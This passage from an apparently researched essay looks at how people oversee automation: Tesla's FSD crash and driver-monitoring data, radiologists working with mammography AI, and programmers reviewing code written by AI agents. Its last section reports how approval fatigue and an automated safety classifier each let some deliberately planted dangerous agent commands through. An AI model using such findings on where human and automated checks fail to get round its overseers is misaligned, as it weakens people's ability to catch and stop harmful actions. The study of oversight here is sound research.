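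A lower collision rate would not show that owners were vigilant, either, because good software can make up for poor attention. From 2024 to 2025, the rate of major collisions with FSD fell by about 40% on every type of road except highways, but better software could easily have hidden a decline in attention. On highways, where there is usually less for the driver to correct and one would expect complacency to appear, the rate rose by 17%. That rise could be chance, because the 2024 rate is based on only 29 collisions.

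Automatic emergency braking allows a rough comparison between owners and engineering drivers. On local streets in North America, it activated 84% less often when owners supervised FSD than in manual driving. On local streets in Europe, it activated about as often when engineering drivers supervised FSD as when owners drove manually. Owners may have been more cautious than the professionals, taking over early or switching FSD off where it struggled, while the engineering drivers let it continue. But the European figure is based on 37 activations in 54,000 miles, and the streets and software also differed.

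### Which crashes Tesla counts

Tesla's definition of a collision captures crashes between cars better than crashes with people. Hitting an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 60 kilometres per hour slows a two-tonne car by only about 2 kilometres per hour. Even a fatal crash like the one in Tempe could therefore fall below Tesla's threshold, unless an airbag or similar restraint goes off. The manual figures have the same gap, but the comparison may still leave out errors that matter most in cities.

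Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal contrast this with the 30 seconds that federal crash reporting uses. If a driver switches FSD off because it made a mistake and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla.

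They also object to Tesla's claim that FSD is far safer than the average American driver. Tesla counted airbag deployments in its own cars but tow-away crashes in the national data, which include many milder crashes. It also compared its relatively new cars with a much older national fleet. In a note on its methods, Tesla replies that it chose the federal data closest to its own definition, and that the most direct comparison is between its own cars with and without FSD. That comparison avoids both problems, but it still depends on when owners choose to use FSD.

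### Few warnings

Tesla also reports that North American owners made 513 million lane changes with FSD over two months in late 2025. In 2.5% of them, the car had warned the driver within the previous seven seconds to look at the road or touch the wheel. Tesla concludes that drivers "remain highly attentive".

But a warning requires the car to notice the inattention:

share with a warning = share with an inattentive driver × chance that the car warns them

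Assuming no false alarms, 2.5% of drivers would have been inattentive before a lane change if the car warned every inattentive driver, and 25% if it warned only one in ten. Tesla's dashboard does not report how often the car warns inattentive drivers, so the data can't distinguish between these cases.

Drivers can be inattentive without triggering a warning. The car may let them look away for a few seconds, and they can learn how long they have, as Mueller and colleagues found with Autopilot. They can also face the road while thinking about something else. The monitoring can fail in more obvious cases too. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the federal road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. Forty-three sleeping drivers among so many Teslas don't show how common this is, but they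 are a reason to test the monitor before treating a lack of warnings as proof of attention.

Tesla's figures on fatigue have the same weakness. On highways, its cars detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. Supervising may be less tiring than driving, but Tesla says its drowsiness warning responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If those include drifting in the lane, a tired person would show fewer of these patterns while FSD was steering.

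Researchers can test a driver-monitoring system by having people look away on purpose, or by comparing its warnings with independent recordings of where drivers look. Either method would provide an estimate of the missing term in the formula.

### What European authorities decided

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for use in the Netherlands in April 2026. RDW relied heavily on the driver monitoring, which it called continuous and strict. It also warned that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, so data from North American owners is limited evidence about the European version.

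According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW spent more than 3,000 hours testing the system on tracks and public roads and checked how Tesla had collected its data. But RDW compared recent Teslas without FSD with test vehicles that had it, so the comparison combined the effect of the software with the effect of a different kind of driver.

*Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety evidence. Seven traffic safety researchers told Reuters that the gap in mileage made comparing crash rates impossible, because FSD had covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles in the European tests, compared with hundreds of millions driven manually. The problem is the small FSD sample, in which no more than about one collision would be expected, since a large comparison group does no harm.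 Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, reports that 10 of 11 researchers consulted in an earlier Reuters investigation criticised the figures Tesla gave regulators. The Dutch minister nevertheless refused to pause or reopen the approval.

The approval has since produced the data that the European tests lacked. RDW reported that by June 2026 nearly 40,000 cars with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. If this meant no collisions by Tesla's definition, it would be strong evidence, because owners driving by hand would have had about 15 over that distance. However, the average car had covered only about 600 kilometres since the approval, so many owners were still getting used to the system. RDW now requires monthly reports instead of annual ones, which could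 show whether the record holds as owners become used to the system.

Seven other countries had granted national approvals by October. EU-wide approval needs support from 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the next meeting is on 15 December, and Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour. The European Commission still wants safety changes to the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. One change has already come through the Dutch regulator, and the car may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026).

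### Robotaxis with and without a monitor

In June 2025 Tesla began offering rides in self-driving taxis in Austin, Texas. An employee rode in each car as a safety monitor, usually in the front passenger seat, where they could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. In January 2026 Tesla began carrying some passengers without a monitor in the car.

After the launch, Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly claimed that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver. Even if that were true of owners' cars, it would describe the combined safety of the software and the owner supervising it.

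The robotaxis' own crash record is more relevant. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis, nearly all from trips with a monitor. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage. Outsiders extrapolated from a chart in Tesla's financial results and estimated that the robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles. That works out to one crash per 57,000 miles. The rate would be one per 43,000 miles if the distance was 600,000 miles, and one per 71,000 if it was a million. With only 14 crashes, chance makes the rate at least as uncertain as the mileage estimate does.

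Tesla's European drivers reported no collisions over a similar distance, but the two records are not comparable. The European drivers sat behind a steering wheel, and the federal reports include low-speed crashes that Tesla's definition would exclude, as well as crashes that were another driver's fault.

Predicting what would happen without a monitor requires knowing how many crashes the monitors prevented. Suppose no monitor could have prevented seven of the 14 crashes, such as another car hitting a robotaxi waiting at a red light, and the other seven were errors by the car that the monitor failed to correct. The table shows what the same cars would do over the same distance without a monitor.

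| Monitor's miss rate | Crashes with a monitor | Crashes without one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 14 |
| 50% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 14 | 77 |

The crash count alone is consistent with every row of the table. The even split between the two kinds of crash is also invented, and outsiders had little chance of finding the real split because Tesla regularly redacts the details of its crash reports. The count of crashes with monitors is still useful as a rough minimum for how many would happen without them, if the software and roads stay the same and monitors rarely cause crashes themselves, for example by stopping the car abruptly in traffic.

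Removing the monitors makes it possible to estimate how many crashes they had been preventing. If the cars had one preventable crash per 100,000 miles with a monitor and one per 20,000 without, the monitors' miss rate would have been 20%. This comparison requires both groups of cars to run the same software on the same streets at the same times, but Tesla has good reason to remove monitors first where it expects the least trouble. Staff can also supervise a car remotely or from another vehicle, so an empty front seat does not prove that nobody is watching. Tesla could settle much of this by publishing the miles driven with and without a monitor and every instance of a monitor stepping in.

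## Radiologists reading scans with AI, in studies and in clinics

Medical imaging research includes comparisons of the same people doing the same job in a test and at work, which the driving studies lack. Much of this evidence comes from breast screening, in which radiologists examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and recall a woman for further tests if they see something suspicious. Cancer is rare among the women screened, usually about one in 100 or fewer.

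Software can mark suspicious areas or sort the images by risk, but a radiologist normally still decides. The radiologist is therefore an unusual overseer, doing the whole task as well as checking the software. The software makes a hazardous error when it fails to mark a cancer, and the radiologist catches that error by recalling the woman anyway. The radiologist should also dismiss any marks on healthy tissue, because a needless recall causes anxiety and sometimes a biopsy.

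### Reading scans that affect nobody

Researchers often test AI software for reading mammograms in a reader study. They collect past mammograms from women whose later medical history shows whether they had cancer. Radiologists then read the images, often once with the software and once without it, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The radiologists know that their answers won't affect any patient's care.

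At a rate of seven cancers per 1,000 women, 200 ordinary mammograms would include one or two cancers, too few to measure how many a radiologist misses. Researchers therefore add more cancer cases to the set, sometimes until half of the images come from women with cancer.

In a study, the prevalence effect and the knowledge that researchers are scoring them may help radiologists catch more cancers, but having less at stake than in a clinic may make them less attentive. Researchers may also withhold information that helps in a clinic, such as a woman's earlier mammograms.

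### The rise of computer-aided detection

The older generation of software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks areas of a mammogram for the radiologist to review. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the early studies supporting CAD were laboratory tests of whether the software could mark cancers on selected images.

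In a 2003 reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women whose cancer was discovered only after a screening that had found nothing. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of their readings of these images with CAD and 32% without it. They also recalled 24% of the women who had no cancer when they used CAD, compared with 17% when they didn't.

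CAD spread quickly after Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

By then a team led by Joshua Fenton had published discouraging results from ordinary practice, based on 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. Their radiologists then recalled 84.0% of women with cancer, up from 80.4%, but the CAD period included only 156 cancers, so the increase could be due to chance. The recall rate for women without cancer clearly rose, from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The facilities found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 4.15 before it.

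Other results were more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes research by Gromet's group in which CAD helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. A randomized trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

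Larger studies of American practice still found no benefit. An analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at centres that adopted CAD, while the share of cancers found did not change. Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain them.

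### False alarms, weak software or lost vigilance

Automation complacency could explain CAD's disappointing results if radiologists relied on it and overlooked cancers it failed to mark. But the results could also have been disappointing because CAD raised too many false alarms, or because it rarely pointed out anything a radiologist would have missed.

Signal detection theory helps to separate these explanations. The table uses the formulas given earlier, in which d′ measures how well a reader can tell scans with cancer from scans without it.

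| | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer recalled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 reader study, without CAD | 32% | 17% | 0.50 |
| 2003 reader study, with CAD | 42% | 24% | 0.51 |
| Fenton's seven facilities, before CAD | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 |
| Fenton's seven facilities, after CAD | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 |

The values are much lower in the reader study because earlier readers had already missed its cancers. In both settings, though, CAD left d′ almost unchanged. It made radiologists more willing to recall women in general, but no better at choosing which ones. So in this case the laboratory results predicted the clinical results quite well. The false alarms in the reader study pointed to what Fenton's team later found, although the rise from 32% to 42% would by itself have suggested a benefit.

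The software was also weak. In the 2003 study, it placed 340 marks and marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 women who had one, or about 21 marks for each cancer marked. In a clinic, where cancer is far rarer, nearly every mark is false. Lehman and colleagues estimate that even under what they call the most optimistic view, that CAD helps radiologists find 20% more cancers, it would produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer. Radiologists may reasonably learn to dismiss nearly all marks, but they will probably dismiss some useful ones too.

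The best evidence of lost vigilance comes from 107 radiologists in the Lehman data who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. They caught 89.6% of cancers without CAD and 83.3% with it, so their miss rate was 1.6 times as high with CAD. Complacency would explain this difference, and also the result of a large reader study cited by Lehman and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal if CAD had left them unmarked.

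But this was a subgroup analysis, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those mammograms as in the whole study, there were about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. A few more misses would have removed much of the difference. Some radiologists also used CAD at one site but not at another, so other differences between the sites could have affected the results.

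A change in the software's performance can also look like a change in the people overseeing it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites. The software's results differed from those in earlier tests on past mammograms, so the threshold for calling an image suspicious needed adjusting. The AI did not influence patients' care in this trial run, but if it had, a hospital might have seen results get worse and blamed its radiologists.

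### Better in the clinic than in the laboratory

Reader studies may also underestimate how well radiologists do at work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. The radiologists made significantly better decisions in the clinic, and differed less from one another, than in the laboratory.

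This fits the idea that people care more when a patient depends on them. But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had CAD in the clinic and not in the laboratory. CAD probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since it seems to have helped little elsewhere, but it makes the comparison less reliable.

Soh and colleagues tried to keep the conditions more alike, and their results went in the opposite direction. Ten expert readers each reread 200 mammograms that they had read in the previous five years. Their overall scores tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, mostly because they seemed to catch more of the cancers, though that increase was not statistically significant.

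The way the researchers chose the images may partly explain that result. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical catch rate at about 50% before the test began. If readers caught 90% of the cancers they had caught before and 30% of those they had missed, because their judgement varies from day to day, they would catch 60% in the test without being any more attentive. A set mostly of cancers that readers had caught would make them look better in the clinic for the same reason.

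Where radiologists read test images seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* reports no significant overall difference between Australian radiologists who read them at workshops and those who read them at their workplaces, though both groups knew that it was a test.

Much of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared the original screening decisions on 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with the decisions of three radiologists in a reader study.

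| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Reader study, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 |

The radiologists in the reader study were more vigilant than those in the clinic, judged by the cancers they caught, but much worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, as measured by d′. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to recall women. The readers also lacked the earlier mammograms and patient information available in the clinic, and they were different people from the original screeners, so their lower d′ is weak evidence that they were less skilled.

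These results show that no single correction works for all reader studies. The Swedish radiologists missed 39% of cancers in the clinic and 19% in the reader study without AI, so their miss rate in the clinic was about twice the rate in the study. Applying that factor to Gur's radiologists would move their results in the wrong direction. It would also ignore false alarms, which were about 20 times as common in the Swedish reader study as in screening. The size and direction of any correction depend on how many cancers the researchers put in the set of scans, what information they gave the readers and which errors they counted.

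### The Swedish trial

Newer AI has done better than CAD in real screening programmes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the largest randomized trial, which took place in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

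Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both cases. Screening with AI was followed by 12% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The rise in the detection rate makes the improvement look larger than the difference in interval cancers does. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, while interval cancers differed less, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones found with AI would probably have appeared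 after the two-year follow-up or never caused symptoms. If both groups had the control group's total of 355, the detection rates would be about 77% with AI and 74% without it.

The trial resembled ordinary use in some ways. Radiologists were doing their normal jobs in a national programme, their decisions affected real women, and cancers were as rare as usual. But the radiologists had moderate to high experience, worked at only four sites with one AI system, and could see when the AI was helping them.

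The trial followed the women for two years, but the radiologists used the AI in it for at most 20 months. Combined results for that period can't show whether the radiologists' attention was declining by the end. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, recommends continuously monitoring how AI affects screening, including how the effect changes over time.

The trial also shows why oversight can become less thorough without making screening worse. The AI took over part of the second radiologist's job for low-risk images. Even if the remaining radiologist caught fewer of the AI's errors than two would have, the AI might have found enough other cancers to compensate. The number of interval cancers reflects the combined performance of the AI and the radiologists, so it can't be used to determine how often radiologists caught cancers that the AI had missed.

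### Routine screening in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could choose whether to use AI software from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

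The software tagged over half of the examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag before they read the images. It also had a "safety net", an alert that prompted radiologists to reconsider when they judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In these cases the AI was checking the radiologist, although the second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

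The "normal" tags are more informative about human oversight, because when the AI gives one to an examination that shows cancer, only a radiologist can catch the error. The researchers ran the AI on every examination, including those in the control group, so we can compare how many of these errors readers caught with and without its help.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations the AI tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
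| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

If the AI made such errors equally often in both groups, radiologists working with AI caught only 55% as many of them as radiologists in the other group. Just one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer in over half of the AI group's examinations, so the effect on a radiologist who saw the tag could be even larger.

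There are several reasons to be cautious about this figure. With so few cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 15. The counts are also not adjusted for differences between radiologists. Some radiologists chose their viewer after seeing the tag, and those who noticed a problem in a "normal" examination may have switched to the other viewer, which had better tools for examining it. That would have shifted cancers into the control group. The radiologists using AI were also just as likely to send these examinations to a consensus meeting, which would be surprising if they had stopped looking.

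Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. The difference could be a sign of complacency, but normal images also take less time to read, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

Even if the tags did reduce attention, any cancers missed as a result were far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts. The radiologists using AI found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36, or 16 more.

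The cancers found under "normal" tags amounted to about one per 7,700 examinations. A radiologist reading 200 such examinations a week would find one about every nine months, too seldom to learn from experience how often the AI is wrong.

This study reflects working conditions better than the Swedish trial in one respect, because radiologists could ignore the AI or use it in ways the researchers had not planned. That freedom also made the groups harder to compare. Eisemann and colleagues describe the period as a learning phase and warn that radiologists may interact with the AI differently as they get used to it.

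### Deliberately wrong advice

Experiments can measure how people respond to AI errors without waiting for rare ones to occur. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In one, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

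Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures compare ratings made with wrong advice to ratings made with correct advice, which may have improved them, so they don't show how much wrong advice harmed the radiologists compared with working alone. The scale has several steps, so a wrong rating doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. Nobody's health depended on the answers, which might have made the radiologists less careful than they would be at work. But the advice was wrong 12 times in 40, far more often than real systems are, and that might have made them more suspicious.

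A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI while the researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader caught 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI, so the miss rate about doubled, from 29% to 61%. The catch rate with AI was 55% of the unaided rate, almost exactly the ratio in the German data. The agreement is partly luck, given how few cancers and readers were involved, but two very different designs found an effect in the same direction.

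A radiologist may have good reason to change their mind after seeing an AI's marks, so relying less on the marks is not always the right response. When the radiologists studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed without it. But they also recalled far fewer healthy women, and d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.8. They were following an AI that the researchers had set to be as cautious about recalls as an ordinary screening radiologist. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this general shift towards the AI's standard, which can be useful, from accepting its mistakes in individual cases.

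Training may not be enough to keep physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it helped. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so some apparent trust in machines may be trust in advice generally.

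A more direct remedy is to withhold the AI's opinion until the radiologist has formed their own. The German safety net did this for suspicious images, though the "normal" tags appeared beforehand. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as an additional independent reader and radiologists did not see its results during their own readings. A radiologist who doesn't know the AI's conclusion can't defer to it on a particular image, but might still relax because another reader will check the case.

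### When the AI is switched off

Doctors who use AI every day may also do worse without it. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, it increased the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

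In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such AI. The study included only colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the AI may not have caused it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and those examined without the AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients. Seasonal changes or other trends could also have contributed.

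The figures don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. If half of them did, the doctors' miss rate among those patients rose from 43% to 55%, a factor of 1.3. If only 35% did, it rose from 19% to 36%, a factor of 1.9.

This result, which many people describe as a loss of skill, could equally be a loss of attention. The doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma when they looked straight at it, but searched less thoroughly, perhaps out of a habit of waiting for the AI to highlight something. A loss of attention seems more plausible because three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose much skill, but neither was measured in the study.

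Researchers could test the doctors' skill by showing them recorded images of adenomas and telling them to look for one in each. If they recognised as many as they did before they began using AI, their skill would be intact. Eye tracking and bowel inspection time could then show whether they searched less carefully during real procedures.

Loss of skill and loss of attention need different remedies. Regular practice without AI could preserve skill, but it might do little for attention if doctors concentrate during practice and relax when the AI returns. Attention could recover quickly once a doctor knows the AI is off, although 20 minutes was not enough for a full recovery in Parasuraman's flight simulator.

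## Programmers reviewing the work of AI coding agents

An AI coding agent takes a goal in ordinary language, then reads files, edits code and runs commands to achieve it. The programmer who set the goal usually also oversees its work. Programmers working with an agent mostly check code the agent has written, whereas a radiologist working with AI still reads the whole scan.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about overseeing coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Before the agent starts, developers can write standing instructions and forbid certain actions. They then agree on a plan with the agent, often breaking the job into small pieces. They can watch the agent work and interrupt it, but most rarely did. Afterwards they inspect the changes, run tests, and accept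 the result or send it back.

The developers found this last step hard because they had not written the code, and because each correction could change something they had already checked. Some took shortcuts, such as assuming the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. How much they read also depended on the stakes. One developer read every line that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

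Reviewers get little feedback on their mistakes. A driver who misses a car's error may find out within seconds, but a defect in code can pass every test and do no harm until a customer asks for a refund weeks later. By then the reviewer has approved many other changes and may never hear about the defect.

### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students. The users said they checked its work less when they were in a hurry, the task mattered little, or the AI had done well before. Some did this knowingly, while others noticed only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

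The researchers then gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible failure for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The visible failure made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The code with the silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In one task, for example, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds.

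Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in their work, they could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent. They readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average reflects the researchers' choice of defects as much as the participants' performance.

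Few of the 43 misses came from people who had made no effort to check:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In the last 14 misses, the reviewers had investigated a specific risk, and in nine of them they had evidence of the defect in front of them. These reviewers also needed to know what to test and how to interpret the result, so more attention alone would not have been enough.

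Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better. One said that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect the tasks might contain traps. Practice may explain part of the improvement. If the rest came from learning that they had missed errors, programmers who never find out about their misses would probably do no better than participants did in the first round.

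Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen only to about 39%, the rate among people who met the silent defect before the visible failure. The group with the lowest rate had only six people, so chance may have played a large part, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

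### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the silent defect, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. Confidence hardly changed in the second round, even though they had just seen their earlier results.

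Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. However, the ratings may be higher for fixed defects partly because finding a defect made participants feel thorough. Participants also spent longer when they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they didn't, but fixing a defect itself takes time.

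The researchers recorded eye movements with smart glasses, and heart rate and breathing with a watch. None of these measurements reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from people who missed it. Those who fixed one spent more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged vigilance by counting keystrokes or messages to the agent could therefore be misled.

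*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In it, 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a rule. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

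The programmers did better than chance at telling incorrect assertions from correct ones, rejecting 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6, and their criterion favoured acceptance. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong. Errors are rarer at work, and research on the prevalence effect suggests that the bias towards acceptance would be stronger there.

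Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Participants were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none.

### Are people more careful in the laboratory?

The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had several reasons to be more careful than programmers at work. They wore recording equipment and reviewed one small function at a time, and the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks. But nobody was going to use the code, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve as much effort. Programmers at work also know their own project, which may help them see what could go wrong.

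A single session can't show what happens as people get used to an agent. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or modifying files, unless users changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

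Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

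The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring, so being observed gave them no particular reason to read the requests. They also had nothing to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and developers whose own database was at risk might have caught the dangerous request more often. The decline over the session fits earlier research on vigilance, but the testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not report how it chose when the dangerous request would appear.

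Anthropic used the study to promote auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides which actions to block. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six. Using both would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers added so little because they caught few dangerous commands overall, and an even smaller share of those the classifier missed.

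### Approving less and interrupting more

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect overseer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were harmful. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But they have more reasons to reject a plan, since it can be unsuitable without being dangerous.

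Many users no longer see every approval request. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscriptions. A trial in which somebody approves every action would therefore be a poor model of the way many people now work.

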